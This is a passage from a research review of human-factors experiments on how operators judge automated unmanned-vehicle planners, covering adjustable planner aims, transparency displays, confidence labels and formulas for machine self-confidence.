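Participants' choices matched the planner's recommendation only about 35 per cent of the time. Random choice among eight vehicles would match it 12.5 per cent of the time, so some of these matches were probably coincidence. Many participants said they did not rely on either planner. They knew which properties each planner used but not how heavily it weighted them, and several thought the more complete planner gave too much weight to fuel. If it did, participants were right to overrule it, so the low match rate isn't necessarily a fault.

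Reported trust did not differ significantly between the planners, although one of them had an obvious blind spot. But participants matched the recommendation most often when they saw a single option from the more complete planner. The researchers suspected that this was partly due to time pressure, and that participants spent so long looking things up that they took the recommended vehicle to avoid the penalty.

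Showing all eight options also had a drawback with the more complete planner, because the enemy detected participants' vehicles more often than when the plot showed one or four options. The researchers attributed this to clutter, and suggested that people were more careful about detection when they knew that the planner did not account for it. The planner's ranking may also have contributed, since a planner that accounts for detection tends to leave the riskiest vehicles out of its top four, while a plot of all eight includes them.

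In two extra missions without a time limit, participants could switch between the displays. They almost never chose to see a single option. They tended to choose four options with the more complete planner and eight with the planner that ignored detection, so they asked to see more options when they had a known reason to doubt the advice. This was sensible, and a fixed display would have prevented it.

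All of this evidence comes from people whose only task was to choose a plan. The operator in the MIT mission also has to identify targets and answer messages, and may have little time to look up alternatives. The researchers accepted that a single option might work better in such conditions, because people might simply trust it. Decisions would then be faster, but only as good as the planner's.

### Letting operators change the planner's aims

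Several of the Air Force participants wanted to know how the planner weighted each property. Designers could go further than showing the weights and let operators set them, so that the plans they compare are already closer to what they want.

*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) describes an early test of this idea by Forest and colleagues, with only six participants. They planned drone missions in advance, in some cases using sliders to set the weight of five factors, such as risk and distance. They were told to destroy the most valuable targets in the least time. By that standard, they made the best plans when they could not adjust the weights, but they gave their highest ratings to the version with the most control and trusted its plans more.

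The participants said afterwards that they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they were willing to accept. So the plans they made with the sliders may have been better by their own standards and worse by the experimenters'. Scoring the plans can't resolve this, because the participants and experimenters disagree about what the score should measure.

Clare and colleagues ran a larger experiment in the OPS-USERS simulation, where the operator has to make these decisions during a mission. They divided 30 people, most of them students, among three versions of the planner. Ten people had the original objective function and could not change it. Ten could choose one of five aims at a time, such as area coverage or target tracking. The last ten could switch on any combination of the five. Everyone ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant instructions and one with instructions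 that changed every five minutes.

The three groups did not differ significantly in how much of the map they searched, how many targets they found, how long they tracked them or how many hostile ones they destroyed. With ten people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement, but it gives no sign of a large one. The differences appeared in how people worked:

| | Fixed aims | One aim at a time | Any combination |
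|---|---|---|---|
| Average changes to the objective function per mission | Not possible | 28.3 | 12.4 |
| Visits to the comparison tool with at least one change | Not possible | 67% | 36% |
| People who destroyed a target while the rules forbade it | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |

Choosing one aim at a time suited simple instructions. The changing mission began with an order to search as much of the map as possible, and in those first five minutes the people who could choose only one aim at a time found more targets than either of the other groups. But most instructions combined several aims, such as tracking every target while saving fuel. To get an acceptable plan, this group had to switch back and forth between aims, and they made more than twice as many changes as the people who could combine aims.

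Clare and colleagues think this extra work explains why three people in the group destroyed hostile targets before they had permission, though they also mention inexperience and poor training as possible causes. Only three people made this error, but it is a serious one. The main performance measures didn't capture it because destroying a hostile target counted as a success.

Two tests measured situation awareness. In the first, the people who could combine aims answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other two groups, although one of those comparisons fell just short of significance. In the second, people had to correct the label on an unknown target after a message revealed whether it was hostile, and both groups with adjustable aims did better than the group with fixed aims. The extra control did not seem to overload anyone. The three groups were busy for about the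 same share of the mission, and at two points in the changing mission the people who could combine aims replied to messages faster than the group with fixed aims.

Clare and colleagues suggest that setting the planner's aims kept people more involved in the mission. This explanation fits the results, but they arrived at it afterwards, and the experiment did not measure involvement separately.

People who could combine aims also gave the highest ratings to their own confidence and performance, but their results were no better than anyone else's and they were no more satisfied with the planner's plans. Their extra confidence therefore seems to have come from having more control rather than from getting better plans. A designer who judged the display by operators' ratings alone would wrongly conclude that it had improved performance.

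Control also did not remove the suspicion that the planner was making mistakes. One participant who could combine aims wrote that the planner made obviously poor decisions and that "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things". Participants had only about 45 minutes to learn the system and knew little about how the planner worked. They trusted the planner less when a plan looked illogical to them, even if the plan was good.

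The instructions seem to have mattered more than the version of the planner. People found 11 per cent more targets in the mission with changing instructions, whichever version they had. Clare and colleagues could not tell whether the new instructions guided people better or reminded them of their goals.

### How often operators use the comparison

Everyone in that experiment could also try a what-if assignment, and Clare later counted how often they did. As noted earlier, they did so for about 17 per cent of proposed plans at first and about a third after five minutes, across 60 missions. So even later in the mission, people judged about two-thirds of the planner's proposals without testing a change of their own, though they could still see each proposal next to the current plan.

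The figure may have risen for several reasons. People were still learning the system in the opening minutes, when they were also busiest. In half the missions, new instructions at the five-minute mark gave them a reason to look for something different. The records do not show which reason mattered most.

More what-if assignments did not clearly go with better results. Clare compared the missions that covered the most ground with those that covered the least and found no significant difference in the rate of what-if assignments. The high performers also spent less time evaluating new plans. The tool could still be useful, since people may have used it mainly when a plan looked doubtful. Heavy use would then reflect difficult decisions as well as careful ones.

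Comparing plans also takes time away from other tasks. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012), 29 people ran three 15-minute missions in the same simulation. The system initially prompted them to look at a new plan every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, but they could change the interval or turn the prompts off. Missions that began with more frequent prompts had significantly worse results.

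People did not correct for this very well. They changed the interval in 62 per cent of the missions, but tended to stay close to where it had started. The median interval at the end was still 30 seconds in missions that started at 30 seconds, and about 69 seconds in those that started at 120. People who started with the slowest prompts tended to speed them up, although the missions that started that way had better results, so an operator's wish to see more plans is a poor guide to how many are useful.

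### What the score itself contributes

None of these experiments isolates how an operator's decisions change when she can see that a proposed plan scores higher than the current one. All three groups in the adjustable-aims experiment had the comparison tool, so their results cannot show what effect it had. The Air Force participants chose among new options and had no current plan to keep. One StarVis group worked without the extra display, but StarVis shows scheduling problems rather than a score.

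A clean test of the performance plot on the MIT screen would have to prompt operators at set times, whatever the score. Otherwise, operators without the plot could still tell from the flashing button that the new plan scores higher. The test could then show the score to some operators and hide it from others, and do the same with the current plan, to separate the effect of the score from the effect of the side-by-side comparison.

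The test would also need some proposals that score higher but serve the mission worse. Suppose operators without the score accept 70 per cent of the good proposals and 40 per cent of the bad ones, and operators with the score accept 85 and 60 per cent. Sensitivity is about 0.78 in both groups, so the score has made operators more willing to accept proposals but no better at telling good ones from bad.

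Yet the score would improve results if most proposals were good. If 80 per cent were good, the share of right decisions would rise from 68 to 76 per cent. If only half were good, the share would fall from 65 to 62.5 per cent. The same display could therefore look helpful in one experiment and harmful in another, depending on how many bad plans the experimenters included.

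## Do predicted outcomes help operators accept good plans and reject bad ones?

Predicted outcomes help operators accept more of a planner's good plans and often help them decide faster. The evidence that they help operators reject bad plans is much weaker. Most of it comes from experiments in which the planner recommends one of two options and the researchers make some of its recommendations wrong. These tasks are simpler than the MIT mission, but every decision has a right answer.

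### Three levels of transparency

Many of these displays follow the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. It builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person notices the elements of a situation, understands them together and predicts what will happen next. The SAT model sets out what a display should reveal to support each of these steps. Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, express the levels as questions that an operator should be able to answer:

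| Level | Operator's question | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aims | What is the planner trying to do? | Send the boat to the harbour mouth. |
| 2. Reasoning | Why? | Speed matters most, and the boat is closest. |
| 3. Projected outcomes | What should I expect to happen? | The boat will arrive in six minutes with a third of its fuel left. |

Designers can add uncertainty to the third level, for example by marking the arrival time as doubtful because of fog. The model does not require all three levels at once. Sadler and colleagues note that an operator in a hurry might need only the aims and the projected outcomes, since reading the reasoning takes time.

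Experimenters have rarely shown people projections without the reasoning behind them. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and found that all of them added each new kind of information to what was already displayed, so people who saw projections usually saw the reasoning as well.

In the most common task, the planner recommends plan A and offers plan B as the alternative. The participant has to choose one and cannot edit either plan or ask for a third.

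### Defending a base

Two experiments from IMPACT, the base-defence project described earlier, used this task. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant used each of three displays for eight missions. One showed basic information about the plans, another added the planner's reasoning, and the fullest added projected outcomes and uncertainty.

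The planner was wrong in three of every eight missions because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Anyone who accepted every recommendation would therefore have been right 62.5 per cent of the time. Participants performed better as the displays showed more information. Their trust and usability ratings also rose, but their workload and response times did not. Earlier research had found similar gains, but with slower decisions and a higher workload.

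No display could have shown these participants information the planner never had, but a display can show the planner's assumptions. Suppose the planner recommends a fast boat when the commander has just asked for a quiet approach. If the screen shows that speed was given the most weight and that the boat is predicted to be easy to detect, the operator can see the conflict immediately. If it shows only "send the boat", she has to work out for herself whether the plan suits the new order.

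Mercado and colleagues' fullest display added projections and uncertainty together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of the two helped. The second IMPACT experiment added them one at a time. Its 53 students used a display with aims and reasoning, one that also showed projections, and one that showed both projections and uncertainty. The planner was again right in five of every eight missions.

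Adding projections led to more correct choices without raising rated workload. The *F* value, which compares the differences between the three displays with the ordinary variation in people's results, was *F*(2,104) = 10.31. If the displays made no difference, a value this large would occur less than once in 10,000 experiments.

The significant gains were over the display with reasoning alone, and adding uncertainty to projections brought no significant further gain. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency*, reported that performance and reliance on key parts of the interface rose when the interface showed uncertainty, but that usability seemed to fall. That does not show that uncertainty caused the better choices, because people who saw it also saw the projections. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017), which covers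 two experiments with displays based on the SAT model, found that trust also rose with transparency but rose no further when the designers added uncertainty.

### Showing the planner's working

A group at the University of Western Australia has run a longer series of experiments, including the one with 73 students described earlier. Participants choose between two vehicles based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect each one. The weight of each property changes from mission to mission. The map also shows hazards, such as thunderstorms, that change a vehicle's figures if they lie on its route. Participants therefore have enough information to work out the right answer without the planner.

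Suppose travel time carries 80 per cent of the weight in choosing a vehicle. Vehicle 1 would take 40 minutes, and vehicle 2 would take 30 if not for a storm on its route that adds 14. Vehicle 1 is therefore the better choice, at 40 minutes against 44, but the planner doesn't account for the storm and recommends vehicle 2.

A chart that shows only the planner's final figures, 40 and 30 minutes, doesn't reveal the mistake. A fuller chart also shows when the planner has allowed for a storm, with a storm symbol above the vehicle's bar and the number of minutes added. Vehicle 2's bar has no symbol, so an operator who has noticed the storm on the map can tell that the forecast is wrong.

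She still has to decide whether the mistake matters. If the storm added only six minutes, vehicle 2 would take 36 minutes and still be faster. The researchers included harmless errors like this so that participants could not do well by rejecting every plan with a mistake.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* compared the two charts in a study of 193 students and members of the local community. Each participant used one chart for 120 missions. The planner gave accurate information and the right recommendation in 90 per cent of missions for about half of the participants, and in 65 per cent for the rest.

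People with the fuller chart accepted correctly 94 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the others. Their correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average rather than 18, and they rated their workload lower. But accepting correctly here also depended on judging the planner's information, which the fuller chart made easier. Some of the six-point gain may have come from those judgements rather than from choosing better vehicles.

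The fuller chart helped most when the planner was unreliable. People using the plainer chart made fewer correct acceptances if their planner was often wrong, while those using the fuller chart did about equally well with either planner, which suggests they judged each plan on its merits. Reported trust depended on the planner's reliability but did not differ between the charts, so the improvement would not have been visible from a questionnaire alone.

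Correct rejections did not improve. With the more reliable planner, people refused 65 per cent of bad plans when they had the fuller chart and 67 per cent when they had the plainer one. People with the fuller chart and the less reliable planner refused 76 per cent, although the chart showed the evidence of a mistake with either planner. The researchers suspect that people checked the chart less carefully when the planner was usually right, but they did not track where people looked. The reliable planner also made errors in only 12 of 120 missions, some of them harmless, so each person using it had few bad plans to catch.

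Both groups in this experiment saw projected travel times, fuel use and detectability. The fuller chart added the calculation behind those projections. The researchers counted this calculation as the third level of the SAT model because it showed the projected effect of each hazard, but it could equally count as reasoning. Van de Merwe and colleagues cite an earlier review that found that designers interpreted the levels differently, so "level 3" displays may differ between laboratories.

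### Information without a recommendation

All the participants described so far received a recommendation, which might have discouraged them from studying the rest of the screen. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested whether people would use the same information better without a recommendation. They divided 142 students into three groups, which saw no extra information, the plainer chart or the fuller chart. Every student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. The recommendations were right in 82.5 per cent of missions.

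The researchers expected the charts to help more when people had to decide for themselves. The results leaned the other way:

- With recommendations, people who had either chart chose the right vehicle 91 per cent of the time, significantly more often than people without a chart.
- Without recommendations, people who had a chart were right 86 per cent of the time, and the charts made no detectable difference.

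The contrast is suggestive rather than firm, because a direct test of whether the charts' benefit depended on the recommendations was not significant.

The students also contributed to these results. With the planner and a chart, they chose correctly more often than they had when working alone in training (86 per cent) and more often than they would have by following every recommendation (82.5 per cent).

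Projections helped less here than in IMPACT. People with the fuller chart, which showed the working, did not make significantly more correct choices than those with the plainer one, but they reached correct decisions in 15.7 seconds rather than 19.9. People with no chart were faster than either group, at 14.2 seconds. Gegoff and colleagues credit the fuller chart's speed to its simple symbols, since some other experiments have presented the same kind of information in text or complicated graphics.

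Recommendations may also make people less careful, though the evidence is slight. After each choice, students with a chart had three seconds to say whether the planner's information was accurate. They were right 94 per cent of the time without recommendations and 93 per cent with them. The difference was statistically significant but was less than one mission in 60.

### Better judgement or more agreement?

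The main objection to these displays is that they make people agree with the planner more often without making them better at judging its plans, perhaps because an impressive chart looks authoritative. The experiment with 73 students fits this objection, since its fuller display increased agreement but had no detectable effect on sensitivity.

Tatasciore and colleagues combined that result with five others from the same series. Across the six experiments, fuller displays led to more correct acceptances and higher sensitivity, but did not significantly improve correct rejections. With fuller displays, people also made correct decisions faster, reported less workload and more trust, and were more inclined to agree.

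Operators can become better at telling good plans from bad ones without rejecting more of the bad ones. In an invented example, operators with a basic display accept 85 per cent of good plans and reject 70 per cent of bad ones. The other two columns show two ways they might come to accept 92 per cent of the good plans.

| | Basic display | Better judgement | More agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|
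| Good plans accepted | 85% | 92% | 92% |
| Bad plans refused | 70% | 70% | 56% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.56 | 1.93 | 1.56 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.62 |
| Right decisions if 80% of plans are good | 82% | 87.6% | 84.8% |

If operators only became readier to agree, they would accept more good and bad plans alike, and their correct rejections would fall from 70 to 56 per cent. To accept more good plans while still rejecting as many bad ones, they have to get better at telling the two apart. The combined results look more like the middle column, so the objection is wrong if it means that fuller displays only make operators readier to agree.

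But the improvement came almost entirely from operators accepting more good plans. This is useful to an employer who wants operators to stop rejecting sound advice, but less useful to one who relies on them to catch the planner's mistakes. Overall accuracy can hide which kind of decision improved, as the last row of the table shows.

The combined analysis is also limited because all six experiments came from one group and used much the same task, with people who had only just learned it. Each person saw few bad plans, so the analysis could have missed a modest gain in correct rejections.

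The 2022 review by van de Merwe and colleagues is more favourable. In six of its 17 experiments, people responded to a planner's proposals. Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that fuller displays helped people both accept correct proposals and reject incorrect ones in three of these six, and found no effect in a fourth. No drop in decision accuracy was reported in any of the 17 experiments. Response times sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same.

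The review's search ended in January 2021, before most of the Western Australian experiments. The experiments it covered reported their statistics too differently to combine, so van de Merwe and colleagues compared the direction of the findings, and a small experiment could count as much as a large one. Twelve of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts in the task. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments in which correct rejections fell as displays became fuller, so the review's finding of no harm does not hold for the wider literature.

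The results may differ partly because some planners failed more often than others. In the IMPACT experiments, the planner was wrong in three missions out of eight, which gave people a strong reason to look for errors. The planners in Western Australia were usually right at least 80 per cent of the time. People with the reliable planner had a lower rate of correct rejections, which fits this explanation, but no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

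Evidence is mixed on whether people reject more bad recommendations when the stakes are higher. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by Loft and colleagues (2023) on transparency and decision risk, in which a wrong choice on a high-risk mission cost participants more of their bonus. People checked the planner's advice more on those missions and rejected more of its bad recommendations. Tatasciore and colleagues used the same method with 73 students and found that mission risk had no detectable effect on correct acceptances or correct rejections.

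### Pilots who checked less

A NASA experiment shows reduced checking more clearly because it recorded what people looked up before they decided. Sadler and colleagues asked 12 airline pilots to act as ground operators, finding new airports for aircraft that could not land where they intended. All but one had more than 10,000 hours of flying experience. In each of six scenarios, each pilot had to land six aircraft under time pressure, with help from a planner that recommended an airport and runway.

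The pilots used three versions of the display. The first named the recommended runway and gave facts such as its length and distance. The second added the chance, such as 55 per cent, of landing at the first attempt. The third also explained that chance with statements about the weather on the route, the approach and the landing. In every version, pilots could look up the weather broadcasts and airport charts behind the recommendation and ask the planner to assess other airports.

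Trust was highest with the fullest display and lowest with the basic one, while checking showed the opposite pattern. Pilots looked up the weather or charts for 62 to 65 per cent of recommendations with the basic display, but only 28 to 44 per cent with the other two. Adding written explanations to the probability made little or no difference.

Whether pilots looked for a better airport depended on the probability that the planner's best option would succeed. This was at least 80 per cent for half the aircraft and 40 to 65 per cent for the rest. The percentages below show how often pilots looked into other airports.

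| Display | Good chance of landing | Poor chance of landing |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 74% | 73% |
| With probability | 38% | 76% |
| With probability and explanation | 37% | 78% |

When the display showed that a landing was likely to succeed, most pilots stopped looking for other airports. When it showed a poor chance, they kept looking, although the planner had already found the best airport by its own calculations. They seem to have believed its estimate of the risk, but not that the airport was the best available. That makes sense, because a 55 per cent chance of landing at one airport doesn't show whether the others are worse. A comparison with the next-best options might have saved them the search.

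The explanations did not fully convey how the planner worked either. In an interview afterwards, one pilot suggested a decision-making method that was effectively the one the planner already used.

Sadler and colleagues state in their abstract that agreement with the planner rose with transparency, but the effect was not statistically significant. Agreement was already high, between 73 and 95 per cent, so there was little room for it to rise. With only 12 pilots, the experiment may also have been too small to detect a real difference.

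The study cannot show whether checking less was a mistake. The planner always recommended the option that its own calculations rated best, so the pilots had no planted errors to catch, and those who skipped the weather broadcasts saved time. With a less dependable planner, pilots who checked less could miss more bad recommendations. If 20 of every 100 recommendations were bad, and pilots caught a bad one only by checking it, checking 64 per cent of recommendations at random would catch about 13 of the 20, while checking 36 per cent would catch about seven.

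### How much detail is enough?

If people skip information they don't think they need, letting them ask for it may help, because an operator who chooses to see the planner's working might study it more carefully than one who gets it every time. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this idea with their 73 students and again with another 88. In one set of 50 missions, the students could choose the basic or fuller display each time.

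The students chose the fuller display in 39 per cent of missions in the first experiment and 43 per cent in the second, even though it added no waiting time. Of the 161 students, 33 never chose it and 16 always did. In the first experiment, they tended to choose it more often for missions they had rated as harder, but hardly more often for high-risk missions than for low-risk ones.

Students' decisions were no more accurate when they could choose between the displays than when they had either one all the time. In the first experiment, workload ratings were also higher when students had the choice. The researchers could not tell whether students chose the fuller display too rarely. Comparing missions where students chose it with those where they didn't would be misleading, because they saved it for the hard ones.

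Practice seems to have mattered more than choice. In the second experiment, students completed a separate set of 50 missions with each display. Sensitivity was about the same with the basic and fuller displays among students in their first set, but higher with the fuller display among those in their third. A test lasting only a few minutes could therefore underrate a detailed display.

Tatasciore and colleagues note, however, that in other experiments fuller displays did not protect people from the effects of time pressure or of doing extra tasks at the same time, both of which the operator in the MIT mission faces.

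More detail can also leave people feeling that they understand less. Wang (2023), in *Transparency, trust, and level of detail in user interface design*, studied this in simulated searches for people lost in the wilderness. A computer model estimated where the lost person might be, and 25 students used its estimates to send four search teams to different parts of a map. They had up to five rounds to find the person. Each student ran one search with each of four maps:

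- rings around the starting point, showing how likely the person was to be within each distance
- search areas shaded by the probability that the person was there
- a heat map, which also showed differences within each area
- the individual paths that the model had simulated for the person.

These maps forecast the lost person's location rather than the outcome of a plan, but the students' decisions depended on them in a similar way. After each search, the students rated how well they understood the model. Their ratings rose with detail, then fell for the map of individual paths. Trust rose at first and then levelled off.

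Students made the most accurate decisions with the map of individual paths, but also the slowest. As with the adjustable aims, ratings were a poor guide to performance. The result is tentative because each map had only 25 searches, and Wang measured accuracy by how many rounds the students needed to find the person, which depends partly on luck.

The drop in understanding did not recur in Wang's second study, where people rated the most detailed display above the less detailed ones. That study also tested a display that adjusted its level of detail to the user's current trust. With this display, which did not always show all the detail, trust grew about as quickly as with the most detailed display and reached a similar level.

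The position of the information can matter as much as the amount. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed operators in simulated nuclear control rooms. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the equipment it controlled, and the operators responded faster and noticed more faults. In the third, the automation ran the start-up of the whole plant, and separate screens listed its activities. The operators noticed fewer plant faults with those screens than without them, possibly because the screens drew their attention away from the plant.

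## Does showing uncertainty or confidence calibrate trust?

Operators rely on a planner more readily when it reports high confidence than when it reports low confidence, but this has improved their decisions in only some experiments. The fuller displays described above leave operators to find the planner's mistakes themselves, for example by checking storm symbols against a map. A label such as "60 per cent confident" could save effort by showing them which recommendations to check, depending on where the number comes from and what they can do about it.

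### Three reasons to doubt a plan

In the earlier example, the boat has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time. Some of the uncertainty is about events in the world that could delay it, such as fog or movement of the target. The planner can estimate the effect of such events, and the 80 per cent is its estimate.

The planner's model of the world may also be wrong. If its designers assumed calm water and the sea is rough, the true chance may be 50 per cent, but the screen will still show 80 per cent.

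The remaining doubt is whether the solver, the part of the planner that searches for a plan, has missed a better one. The forecast for the boat could be accurate even if an aircraft that the solver never considered has a 95 per cent chance of success. The auction in the MIT simulation, for instance, guarantees only half of the best possible score.

Each of these doubts calls for a different response, and a single confidence figure doesn't show the operator which one to choose. If the fog is the problem, she might send a second vehicle or accept the risk. If the model is wrong, she should look for what it leaves out, such as a report of rough seas. If the solver stopped too early, she can ask for a new plan.

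Tatasciore and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a planner's inputs from confidence in its advice. In the IMPACT experiments, a display could mark the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed as uncertain, but the operator still had to work out whether the fog affected the choice. A confidence level should be easier to act on because it applies to the whole recommendation.

### Why confidence should help

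To illustrate the possible gain, suppose a planner makes 100 recommendations and 75 are right. It marks 60 as "high" confidence, and 54 of those are right. It marks the other 40 as "low", and 21 of those are right. The operator, unaided, is right 70 per cent of the time on every kind of case.

| What the operator does | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| Judges every case alone | 70 |
| Accepts every recommendation | 75 |
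| Accepts "high" and judges the rest alone | 54 + 28 = 82 |
| Accepts "high" and refuses every "low" | 54 + 19 = 73 |

The last row assumes a choice between two options, so that refusing wrong advice means choosing correctly. The operator does best when she treats "low" as a signal to think for herself. If she refuses every "low" recommendation, she does worse than if she had ignored the labels, because slightly more than half of those recommendations are right.

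The labels also have to separate good advice from bad. If 45 of the 60 "high" recommendations and 30 of the 40 "low" ones were right, both groups would be 75 per cent reliable. An operator who accepted every "high" recommendation and judged the other 40 cases alone, getting 28 right, would make 73 right decisions, two fewer than by accepting everything.

Finally, the operator has to be better than the planner on the cases it marks "low". Fog that makes a case hard for the planner may make it hard for her too. Suppose she is right on 80 per cent of the "high" cases and 55 per cent of the "low" ones, which still averages 70 per cent. If she judges only the "low" cases, she gets 22 of them right instead of 28, and the total is 76, only one more than if she accepted everything.

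### Two confidence levels, 131 students

In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues tested confidence labels on 131 undergraduates, using the task of choosing between two vehicles. The planner recommended the right vehicle in 75 per cent of missions. Each student completed 100 missions with a simpler display and 100 with one that also showed the planner's working. They had up to 25 seconds for each mission and learned afterwards whether they and the planner had been right.

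For 67 of the students, the screen also described the planner as "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. In training, the researchers explained that these labels meant 90 and 60 per cent confidence. The labels were accurate, because in every 100 missions 45 of the 50 "highly" confident recommendations were right, as were 30 of the 50 "somewhat" confident ones. The other 64 students saw no confidence information.

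The fuller display raised correct acceptances (from 86 to 91 per cent) and sensitivity (from 1.81 to 2.15) but not correct rejections, as in the research group's other experiments taken together. The confidence labels had no detectable overall effect on accuracy, decision time, workload or trust. The first two columns below compare the two groups of students, and the last two split the missions of the group that saw the labels.

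| | No labels | Labels | "Somewhat" | "Highly" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good advice accepted | 88% | 89% | 87% | 91% |
| Bad advice refused | 73% | 72% | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 1.99 | 1.98 | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (*c*) | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.23 | −0.53 |

The students did use the labels. When advice was labelled "highly" confident, they accepted more of it, both good and bad, decided faster and reported less workload. Their ability to tell good advice from bad did not change significantly. The 64 per cent figure is less certain than the others, because each student saw only ten bad recommendations with that label.

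Tatasciore and colleagues expected low-confidence labels to prompt students to check the fuller display, where they could find the planner's mistakes. The labels should then have helped more with the fuller display than with the plainer one, but they did not.

The researchers attribute the lack of overall benefit partly to the two labels appearing equally often, so that their opposite effects on reliance roughly cancelled out. They also point out that the students had no other task. In earlier studies by Wiczorek and colleagues, alarms that graded the likelihood of a problem worked better than simple on-off alarms, but participants had a second task and less time to check each alarm.

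The labels may also have been too similar in reliability. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) found that pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft were less likely to follow bad advice when a display showed the system's current confidence. In that study, high-confidence advice was right 89 per cent of the time and low-confidence advice only 25 per cent. Some pilots routinely rejected all low-confidence advice, which meant losing some good advice but was usually the right decision. If the students had rejected all "somewhat" confident advice, they would have been wrong 60 per cent of the time.

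The students' own skill also left little room for improvement. They were right in 82 to 84 per cent of practice missions without the planner. If they had accepted every "highly" confident recommendation and judged the rest alone with 83 per cent accuracy, they would have made about 86 or 87 right decisions in 100. The group without labels made about 84, and the group with labels about 85. In the invented example, labels added seven right decisions in 100 compared with accepting every recommendation. Here, even ideal use of them would have added only two or three compared with having no labels, a gain that an experiment of this size could easily miss.

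The labels also didn't indicate what might be wrong with a recommendation. The researchers fixed how many right and wrong recommendations received each label but otherwise assigned the labels to missions at random. A real planner's low confidence would usually have a cause that an operator could investigate, such as fog on one vehicle's route.

### How a planner can calculate its confidence

Tatasciore and colleagues could write accurate labels because they knew which recommendations were wrong. A working planner has to estimate its own chances. Hutchins and colleagues proposed in 2015 that autonomous systems should report "machine self-confidence", but experts had to set the values by hand for each situation. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes a method that calculates them automatically, called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, or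 FaMSeC. It breaks confidence into five factors:

- **Outcome assessment:** whether the plan is likely to produce an acceptable result.
- **Solver quality:** whether the solver is good enough for this task.
- **Model and data validity:** whether the planner's model matches the real world.
- **Alignment with user intent:** whether the planner has correctly translated what the user wants into a task.
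- **Past performance:** how the planner has done on similar tasks.

The first three factors correspond to the three doubts about the boat. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) gives full calculations for outcome assessment and solver quality. It treats the other factors as harder problems and offers partial methods at best. For example, established tests measure how well a model fits recorded missions, but a planner can't use them before its first mission in a new place.

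#### Outcome assessment

Someone first has to set a standard, *z*₀, which is the lowest result that counts as acceptable. The planner then simulates the mission many times. Chance events differ between runs, so the results form a distribution, *f*(*z*). The calculation compares how far results rise above the standard with how far they fall below it:

UPM = ∫ (*z* − *z*₀) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over all results above *z*₀

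LPM = ∫ (*z*₀ − *z*) *f*(*z*) d*z*, over all results below *z*₀

*I*ₒ = (UPMᵏ − LPMᵏ) / (UPMᵏ + LPMᵏ)

UPM and LPM stand for upper and lower partial moment. The constant *k* sets how sharply confidence changes near the middle of the scale, and is 1 in the examples here. Confidence, *I*ₒ, ranges from −1, when every run falls short of the standard, to 1, when every run beats it, and is zero when the gains and shortfalls balance.

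In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, the standard is zero and a plan is equally likely to score 25 or −5. The upper moment is 12.5, the lower is 2.5, and confidence is 10/15, or about 0.67. Confidence is higher than the plan's 50 per cent chance of success because the possible gain is five times the possible loss.

Very different plans can therefore receive the same confidence value. For example, an invented plan might have a 95 per cent chance of scoring 10 and a 5 per cent chance of scoring −38, perhaps because the enemy destroys the vehicle. Its moments are 9.5 and 1.9, so its confidence is also 0.67. The earlier plan fails half the time but loses little, whereas this one fails rarely but disastrously. An operator who saw "good confidence" beside both could not tell which one risked the large loss.

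Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and describe alternatives. One compares only the probabilities of results above and below the standard. On the same scale from −1 to 1, the first plan would score zero and the second 0.9. This suits missions that either succeed or fail, but it doesn't show how bad the second plan's failures would be. A stricter standard also lowers confidence, even if the plan stays the same.

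#### Solver quality

Even a good plan is likely to fail if the mission is hopeless. *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018) compares this to a talented athlete whose team is too far behind to win. In this analogy, solver quality refers to the athlete's ability and outcome assessment to the result of the game.

The calculation compares the solver with a trusted one, which usually has more time and computing power. Running the trusted solver on every mission would be too slow, so the designers run it in advance on a set of sample missions. They use the results to train a model that predicts how well the trusted solver would do on a new mission. During a mission, the planner compares that prediction with simulations of its own plan.

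If the trusted solver's results have mean *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and the planner's have *μ*₂ and *σ*₂, the formulas are:

*H*² = 1 − √[2*σ*₁*σ*₂ / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)] × exp[−¼ (*μ*₁ − *μ*₂)² / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)]

*q* = sgn(*μ*₂ − *μ*₁) × √*f* × *H*, where *f* = |*μ*₂ − *μ*₁| / *R*

Solver quality = 2 / (1 + exp(−*q*/5))

*H* measures how little the two sets of results overlap, from 0 for identical sets to 1 for no overlap. The sign function, sgn, makes *q* negative when the planner does worse than the trusted solver. *R* is the range of rewards across the sample missions, so a gap of one point matters little if rewards vary by thousands. A solver quality of 1 means the two solvers do equally well, a value near 0 means the planner's own solver is much worse, and a value near 2 means it is much better.

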